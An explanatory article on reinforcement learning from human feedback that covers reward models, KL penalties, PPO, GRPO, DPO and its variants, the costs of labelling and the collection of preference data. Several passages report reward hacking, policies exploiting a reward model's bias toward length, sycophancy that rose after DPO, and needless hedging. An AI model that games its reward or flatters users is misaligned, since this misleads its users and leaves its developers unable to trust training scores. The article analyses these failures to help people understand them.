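# Automatic preference scores and variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models

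## How training on human feedback works and where people can be replaced

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with only this training may continue a request instead of answering it. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories, as a web page might, which didn't help the person asking. RLHF adds a training phase in which people compare the model's answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose.

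The method relies on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But human comparisons are slow and expensive, and training now uses far more judgements than people can give. Developers therefore replace human raters with other models. Whether the result still reflects what the raters wanted depends first on which of their jobs the models take over.

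### The InstructGPT recipe

Later work treats OpenAI's version as standard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages, using judgements from about 40 contractors.

Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. This step, supervised fine-tuning, yields a model that already behaves roughly like an assistant. One copy of it becomes the policy, meaning the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Another copy stays frozen as the reference policy.

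Next, the team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to give any answer a single number, higher for answers that contractors would prefer. To produce the training labels, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt the rater judged better, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 labels.

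The last stage was reinforcement learning. The policy wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored the whole answer, and the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with high scores. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A team can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train the policy again, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from the supervised models.

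Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same GPT-3.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same loop on one task, summarising Reddit posts, with almost 65,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to ones people had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The 2022 work extended the method to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, where it is much less clear what "better" means than it is for summaries. Later algorithms such as DPO and GRPO change the final stage, but they still need a source of judgements about which answers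 are better.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model rests on an old piece of statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. The training loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and the higher loss leads to a larger correction to the two scores.

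This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of the contractors' demonstrations to 0. A high score means that an answer would probably be preferred to the alternatives, not that it is good, since the alternatives may all be wrong.

The size of a gap is also easy to misread, because it reflects how often raters choose A, not how much better A is. A gap of 1 could mean that every rater finds the pair close and is unsure, or that 73 raters in 100 are certain about A and the other 27 are just as certain about B. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor to save money, and one label per pair is not enough to distinguish these cases.

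### The objective, and the price of drifting

In the final stage the policy does not simply chase the highest score. It maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's answers, and it pulls the policy towards answers that the reward model rates highly. The other term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two agree. If the policy writes an answer 20 times as often as the reference would, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward.

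Without the penalty, the best possible policy would always give the top-scoring answer to each prompt. With it, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β). If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. At the smaller β, the policy almost always chooses the higher-scoring answer over the other because of a modest difference in score, which may be a mistake.

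Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason bears directly on replacing people. A reward model supplies a proxy reward, the score that training maximises in place of what people actually want, and this score is unreliable for answers far from the model's training data. Optimisation will favour answers that are scored too high, which leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

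The penalty measures only how far the model has moved, though, so it discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model worse on several public benchmarks. Raising β reduced the reward considerably and still did not fully restore performance on two reading-comprehension tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better.

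### Four places for human judgement

People can judge answers at four stages of this process: labelling pairs, scoring answers during training, choosing a checkpoint and the final evaluation. An automatic score that replaces them has a different function at each stage.

To label a pair, a human rater reads two answers and picks one. An automatic judge, a language model prompted or trained to compare or grade answers, can label the same pair under the same instructions. Training on these labels is called AI feedback, or RLAIF when the training is reinforcement learning. The judge replaces the rater's reading and weighing of the answers, so the data won't reflect anything the judge misses.

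Scoring answers during training was automatic from the start. For InstructGPT, a reward model scored the policy's answers by extrapolating from choices that contractors had made earlier. Developers can now replace the reward model with an automatic judge, which may check each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria. Errors are most dangerous at this stage because the optimiser acts on every score and so reinforces answers whose scores are mistakenly high.

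Training also produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and somebody has to choose among them. Raters could compare the checkpoints' answers, but Ouyang and colleagues chose their supervised model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. This seems to have worked well. By the usual measure of prediction error, the supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the data, yet further passes raised both the reward-model score and the ratings from people. Choosing this way is riskier after reinforcement learning, because the checkpoint that best exploits a flaw in the score will rank highest.

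For the final evaluation, the InstructGPT team had people rate answers to prompts from customers absent from the training data. Today a model often does the rating. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and machine-made training data, uses the open model gpt-oss-20b to judge each trained model's answers against the preferred answers in a test set. The answers appear in random order because judges can favour a position. Using a model costs little and is easy to repeat, but if similar models supply the labels, the reward and the evaluation, a blind spot they share will go undetected. Developers therefore check the proxy reward with a reference evaluator, a stronger judge or panel, human or model, that they keep out of training.

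Models have replaced people more in some of these jobs than in others. According to Lambert, models have largely taken over writing demonstrations. Academic studies find that AI feedback performs comparably to human feedback for preference labels, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, automatic judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct answers.

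### What the judgements would cost

Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 needed to train GPT-3. Some models have since used more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, Lambert (2026) puts reinforcement learning at about 5% of pretraining chip-hours for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and more than 1.7 times pretraining chip-hours for Beam in October 2026. These ratios overstate the arithmetic done in reinforcement learning because the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

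Beam is a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the start-up Reflection AI. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that it produced more than 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, in four weeks. If each rollout had needed one human judgement, people would have had to make more than 100 million judgements.

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for AI feedback. *Human or Synthetic?* gives $1.30 to $1.55 for annotators' labour alone, and one to two cents for a synthetic pair, including generating the conversation. Simpler labels are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, a human label cost about eight cents and a GPT-5.2 label cost a tenth of a cent.

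| Kind of judgement | Price each | Price of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference label (Lambert) | $1 to over $10 | $100 million to over $1 billion |
| Human preference label, labour only (*Human or Synthetic?*) | $1.30–$1.55 | $130–155 million |
| Human hate-speech label (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | $0.083 | $8.3 million |
| Synthetic preference pair (*Human or Synthetic?*) | $0.010–$0.019 | $1.0–1.9 million |
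| AI preference label (Lambert) | under $0.01 | under $1 million |
| GPT-5.2 hate-speech label (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | $0.001 | $0.1 million |

Each preference label compares two answers, so pairing the attempts would halve the cost of preference labels, but human labelling would still cost at least $50 million. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as small. At a dollar a label, that contract would buy 500,000 judgements, or one for every 200 of Beam's attempts.

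Time is as much of an obstacle as money. The hate-speech study paid £9 an hour, and its price per label implies that each label took about 25 seconds. At that pace, making 100 million judgements in four weeks would take about 4,300 people working full-time, and reading a long attempt at a programming task takes much longer than 25 seconds.

The bill is hypothetical because no one had to choose between Beam's attempts. *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Reflection rewarded the model for results on tasks such as writing code and running software agents, in isolated computing environments. The sum does show the scale at which reinforcement learning now runs. A request for advice or for a difficult letter comes with no test to run, so training on such requests at anything like that scale needs a reward model or an automatic judge.

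Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but more bias. Buying more labels averages out noise but does not reduce a bias that every label shares, so spending a hundredfold saving on more synthetic labels does not necessarily make the signal a hundred times better.

### What it means to preserve intent

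A score can keep faith with the raters in three senses, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

It is easiest to measure how well a reward model reproduces the recorded labels. Researchers hide some labels from the model and count how often it predicts them. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors they had not trained on, against 72.4% for those they had. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a perfect score was not possible.

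A more demanding standard is rater intent, meaning what raters would endorse on informed reflection under their instructions. A label can differ from this because the rater was tired or did not know enough. Suppose a contractor picks the more fluent of two summaries but would change her mind if she learned that it contains an invented figure. An automatic judge that catches the invented figure and prefers the other summary disagrees with her label but matches her intent. A judge that misses it and prefers the fluent summary is scored as accurate and passes her mistake on to the policy. The stored labels are not enough to identify the better judge, so someone has to go back to the raters with more time or better evidence.

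Raters can follow their instructions carefully and still not serve the purpose behind them. During training, the InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about". Where these priorities conflict, a reward model that reproduced the training labels perfectly would have favoured the wrong answer by the team's own standard. The team also suspected that its instruction to reward "epistemic humility" had made the model hedge. For example, its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that there was no way to predict it accurately. The contractors also had to guess what each user wanted, because they had not written the prompts themselves.

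Stiennon and colleagues had met this problem even earlier, in work on summarisation. They report that in a previous project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. A better reward model would only have learned the labellers' preferences more exactly. The researchers instead worked on the labels. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular individual feedback, set up a shared chat room for questions, and constantly checked labellers' choices against their own.

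## Choosing the training method, which fixes the kind of judgement needed

The training algorithm determines whether the judge compares answers or grades them, and whether the judging can finish before training starts. Because the InstructGPT team used PPO, it needed rankings from its raters to fit a reward model, and then a score for every answer the policy wrote. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs labelled pairs but no scores. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that users leave in a chat product. People are too slow to do the judging if it has to continue during training.

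### Scores for fresh answers

PPO and similar algorithms learn from answers the policy has just generated. The algorithm turns each answer's score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer scored than the policy's usual answer to that prompt. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

To estimate what is usual, PPO trains a value model, a further large network that predicts the final score from the answer so far. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Let A be a token's advantage, and let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises

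min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely. This lets PPO take several steps on one batch without running far ahead of the data.

The value model makes PPO resource-intensive. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* lists four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. PPO is also sensitive to its settings, according to *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025).

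Simpler methods drop the value model and sample several answers to the same prompt instead. REINFORCE leave-one-out subtracts from each answer's score the mean score of the other answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed, uses the mean and the spread of the whole group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge gives four answers to one prompt the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.3, which gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Leave-one-out gives −0.40, −0.13, −0.13 and +0.67. The proportions are the same, but leave-one-out keeps the scale of the scores and GRPO removes it.

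That matters when the judge is noisy. If the judge had scored the four answers 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.58, GRPO would have produced the same advantages from a spread one tenth as wide. Differences that small may mean nothing, yet the policy would learn from them as strongly as from the larger ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves out the division because it inflates the advantages on questions that are much too easy or much too hard, where almost all the scores are the same.

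Subtracting the mean is less harmful. It cancels any constant the judge adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt, so a judge that scores poems too high and code too low does no harm if the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt are correct. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation methods, lists this as one of GRPO's main limitations, because a single number makes it very hard to trace success or failure to particular tokens. If an answer contains nine sound paragraphs and one invented reference, the reference gets the same credit as the sound paragraphs.

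### Fixed pairs, without a reward model

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the same KL-penalised objective used with PPO. For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the policy's probability of answer y, ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of y, and r(y) is the reward.

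1. The objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y)).

2. Define a new policy π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z. Here Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π\*, the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Since Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when the two policies agree, the best policy is π\*.

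3. Solve the definition for the reward: r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible text.

4. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The probability that raters prefer A to B is sigmoid(β log(π\*(A) / ref(A)) − β log(π\*(B) / ref(B))).

5. Put the policy in training in place of π\*, and adjust it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

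−log sigmoid(β log(π(w) / ref(w)) − β log(π(l) / ref(l)))

The policy also serves as a reward model, and its implicit reward for an answer is β log(π / ref). Training resembles ordinary classification of answer pairs.

If β = 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The policy then gives the recorded label a probability of sigmoid(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The chosen answer is already about 7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected answer one twentieth as likely, but the loss is still far from zero, so training continues to widen the gap between the two log-ratios. The size of each correction is proportional to 1 minus the label's probability, here 0.38, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly get larger corrections than pairs it already orders confidently. Rafailov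 and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO trains the policy directly on human labels, without a separate reward model. It needs no answers from the policy during training, so raters can finish all their work beforehand. But as training proceeds, the policy's answers become less like the ones raters compared, and the labels don't cover the new answers. DPO's implicit reward also generalizes less well than a separate reward model. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites accuracy losses of up to 7% relative to explicit reward models on data unlike the training set.

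### When every label looks unanimous

If A wins every recorded comparison with B, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the data only with an infinite gap between their rewards. The formula for π\* then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, the policy overfits however heavily the objective weights the KL penalty. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objection as its reason for looking beyond DPO, and also proposes a DPO variant that corrects for biased AI labels.

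In the worked pair, the margin has to grow from 0.5 to 4.6 to raise the probability of the recorded label from 0.62 to 0.99. At β = 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios must then be 46 instead of 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 10^20 relative to the reference policy. This can happen even when labellers would disagree, because a pair with only one label, like most of those in the InstructGPT data, always looks unanimous.

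Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the reward with the plain probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss is

(gap between the log-ratios − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, the same as the gap in the worked pair. IPO would therefore stop there, where DPO still has a loss of 0.47, and would pull the policy back if the gap grew larger. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment with a small set of fixed choices in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

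However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss restrains only the ratio between the two answers, not the probability of either. If the target gap is 5, log-ratios of −10 and −15 minimise the loss, although both answers have almost vanished from the policy and their probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. DPO can fail in the same way because its loss depends on the same gap.

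SimPO removes the reference policy, which saves memory. It compares the two answers' average log-probability per token and trains the policy until the chosen answer leads by a set margin. Averaging removes the direct effect of an answer's length on its total log-probability. But nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the developer has to prevent drift by other means, such as a low learning rate.

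### Single marks

KTO trains on single answers, each labelled good or bad, instead of pairs. It compares an answer's log-ratio with a baseline, which estimates how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference policy. The loss falls as a good answer's log-ratio rises above the baseline or a bad answer's drops below it. A sigmoid flattens both effects, so an answer already far from the baseline hardly changes the policy. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory of human choice also measures gains and losses from a reference point.

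Marks like these accumulate in any product with a feedback button, and the developer can weight good and bad marks differently if one kind is rare. But they carry less information than comparisons. A user may give a thumbs-down because the question was hard and every answer was poor, or because the answer contained unwelcome news. A comparison removes the effect of the question's difficulty, since both answers respond to the same prompt, but users may still mark down unwelcome news.

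### Pairs judged during training

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the stale pairs with new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a loop. The current policy generates several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The policy then takes a DPO step, with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, before generating new answers. Unlike standard DPO, the method needs a scorer during training, but it needs no value model. It also requires less of the scorer than GRPO does, because the scorer only has to identify the best and worst answers, not measure how far apart they are.

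All the methods so far that use an explicit or implicit reward assume that answers can be ranked on one scale. But preferences are sometimes circular. In an example from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), answer A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. A reward that agreed with all three results would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

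This can happen even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

A reward model trained on such data still produces scores. In the 80-80-90 example, A wins 45% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and C wins 55%. If the dataset has equal numbers of each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives C the top score, and a policy that maximises the score always answers C, even though raters would prefer B to C 80% of the time. With a different mix of pairs, another answer may get the top score even if raters' preferences stay the same.

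Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often raters would choose each. It treats training as a game between two policies. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against the strongest opponent, with a KL penalty to keep both policies near the reference policy. Without the penalty, the solution to the example is to give answer A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. Every answer then wins half its comparisons against this mixture, so no opponent can beat it. Rafailov and colleagues note that such a policy was earlier called a von Neumann winner in the theory of learning from comparisons.

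Self-play preference optimisation approaches the same solution in rounds. In each round, the policy generates several answers, a judge compares them, and the method estimates how often each would beat the current policy. It then raises an answer's log-probability in proportion to how far that win rate is above 50%, or lowers it in proportion to how far the rate is below 50%. The updated policy becomes the opponent in the next round.

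According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, online IPO also reaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, but online DPO generally does not. With only two possible answers, the two methods agree only if raters are evenly split. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's solution depends explicitly on how developers sample the answers for comparison. The choice between fixed and fresh pairs can therefore change which policy training converges to, as well as how quickly it converges.

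Whether the Nash formulation is worth using in practice depends on how often real preferences form strong cycles. It requires a judge that compares pairs of answers throughout training, and it guarantees only that no other policy's answers would be preferred to its own more than half the time. An equilibrium can exist even when all the available answers are bad.

### Fresh answers compared with fixed ones

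The cleanest recent comparison, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), varies only how often the policy supplies new answers. Every run started from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model. Offline DPO used that model's answers throughout. Online DPO and GRPO used answers from the current policy at every step, and semi-online DPO refreshed the model that wrote the answers every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

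They ran the comparison on mathematics and general requests. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the correct one. For general requests, they trained on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with scores from an open reward model called Athene-RM-8B. They then measured the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. The mathematics and chat columns below come from separately trained models.

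| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4-1106 as judge) | Arena-Hard score (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Using fresh answers mattered more than the choice of loss. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard, while online DPO and GRPO each beat the other on one of the two benchmarks. The answers often didn't need to be completely fresh. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as any other method, although training at the same interval was too unstable for chat.

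The mathematics result is based on whether answers were correct. The chat result is weaker evidence about what people want, because a model supplied the reward and other models judged the outcome. Answers grew longer during online chat training as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers. The team therefore chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted score, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, but no person rated the answers.

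The same experiments show that one kind of feedback cannot replace another. Training online on chat scores alone cut MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of reward together gave 57.3% in mathematics and slightly better chat results than chat training alone. The order mattered when training in sequence. A model trained on mathematics first and chat second lost all its gains in mathematics, ending at 33.3% on MATH500.

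Studies disagree on whether PPO or DPO performs better. Rafailov and colleagues, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, reported that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Later analyses found that PPO performed better. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) found PPO ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, whereas better preference data brought gains of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness.

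Such comparisons change both the algorithm and the data, since PPO trains on fresh answers and ordinary DPO on old ones. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that much of PPO's advantage comes from using fresh answers, though they tested GRPO, not PPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning may often produce better results but argues that offline methods still deserve further work, especially beyond the original DPO.

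### What recent recipes combine

Developers rarely choose just one method. Olmo 3 uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a version of GRPO, and each stage takes a different kind of feedback.

The DPO stage of its reasoning model uses about 200,000 pairs that no person or model has compared. For each prompt, the chosen answer comes from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The team calls this delta learning, because the useful signal lies in the difference between the two answers. Training a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9.

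These labels in effect favour the response more like the larger model's, so they reflect people's preferences only as far as that model does. For the non-reasoning version, the team used about 260,000 pairs: 125,000 from delta learning, 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, where a model sides with the user instead of judging the matter for itself, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone than after training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

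In the last stage, programs check mathematics, code and whether answers follow precise instructions. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the reasoning model's 105,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B scores each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. The team dropped the KL penalty and reports that this did not cause overoptimization. This is more plausible when most rewards come from fixed checks, as they do here, than when they all come from a learned judge.

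In single runs at 7 billion parameters, adding both DPO and reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning worked better than adding either alone. The average score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. But an average can obscure gains on one benchmark and losses on another. For the 32-billion-parameter non-reasoning model, the final stage raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 23.3% to 57.9%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 69.7% to 59.8%.

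DeepSeek at first avoided learned judges in training but later relied on them. It trained R1-Zero, the January 2025 experiment that led to R1, using GRPO with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, meaning the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

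*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different solution for tasks without a simple check. DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, which is guided by rubrics and gives its verdicts as text. The policy acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this works with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", so human judgement is needed only for a small set of data to train the judge. Because the same network writes and grades the answers, the same error can affect both its answers and its grades.

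DeepSeek used these rewards to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. To combine them, it replaced the final mixed round of reinforcement learning used for its previous model with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities along the way, by minimising

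sum over teachers of weight × KL(student ‖ teacher)

This is the same divergence used in the KL penalty, but here it draws the student towards its teachers. It gives guidance at every token, whereas GRPO uses a single score. More than ten teachers contributed to the final model.

The student writes the answers so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built from twelve specialists, explains that a student trained only on its teachers' text gets no guidance in the situations its errors create. The approach has spread quickly. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced it, and DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it.

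Distillation can preserve nearly all of what the specialists learned. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), one student recovered 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists that handle both images and text, compared with 79.8% for the strongest earlier method. The method depends on the specialists having branched from the same model as the student, which allowed the team to start by merging their weights. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also starts by merging weights, with five specialists.

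No one judges answers during this kind of distillation. People's preferences reach the student only through the rewards used to train its teachers. A method that passes on 97% of a specialist's gains will probably also pass on most of the bias the specialist picked up from its judge.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Feedback needed | Main strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A score for each fresh answer | Learns from its current answers, with estimates of progress within each answer | Needs a value model and careful tuning; exploits errors in the score |
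| REINFORCE leave-one-out | Scores for several fresh answers per prompt | No value model; keeps the scale of the scores | One score for the whole answer; exploits errors in the score |
| GRPO | Scores for a group of fresh answers per prompt | No value model; well suited to checkable tasks | Magnifies small, possibly meaningless differences in score |
| DPO | Fixed labelled pairs | Simple and cheap; people can finish labelling beforehand | Pairs go stale; one-sided labels override the KL penalty |
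| IPO | Fixed labelled pairs | Stops at a finite gap even when labels are unanimous | Both answers in a pair can still lose probability |
| SimPO | Fixed labelled pairs | No reference policy to hold in memory | Nothing in the loss prevents drift |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Can use ordinary product feedback | Confuses hard prompts with bad answers |
| Online DPO | The best and worst of several fresh answers | Fresh data with a simple loss | Needs a scorer throughout and inherits its biases |
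| Nash learning from human feedback | Predicted preferences between fresh answers | Copes with cyclic preferences | Costly comparisons; unbeaten does not mean good |
| Self-play preference optimisation | Win rates among fresh answers | Approaches the Nash solution with a simple update | Needs many comparisons in every round |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | Teachers' token probabilities on the student's answers | Guidance at every token; combines many specialists | Passes on the teachers' faults |

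## Collecting the human judgements that an automatic score must match

Whichever training method developers choose, they need human judgements to check the automatic score against, but there is little settled practice for collecting them. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers because it was unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective values. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

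### The procedure

Collection starts with written instructions that tell raters what counts as better and what to do when two criteria conflict. Concrete questions work best. The InstructGPT team first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. The team instead asked whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, or denigrated a protected class.

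The choice of raters determines whose preferences the score will reflect. The InstructGPT team chose contractors who passed a screening test for spotting harmful answers and for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. The team still describes the result as matching the preferences of a specific group, mostly its contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. Developers also have to decide whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers. That person knows best what they wanted, but may favour an answer that agrees with them.

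Raters can compare answers or grade them one at a time. Developers usually train on comparisons and keep any grades as extra information. A five-point comparison scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. A scale with an even number of points, like the eight-point one in Anthropic's early work, has no tie, so the rater must pick one answer. With either scale, training usually uses only which answer the rater preferred, but the strength of each preference is worth storing because it may help to predict whether the rater would choose the same way again.

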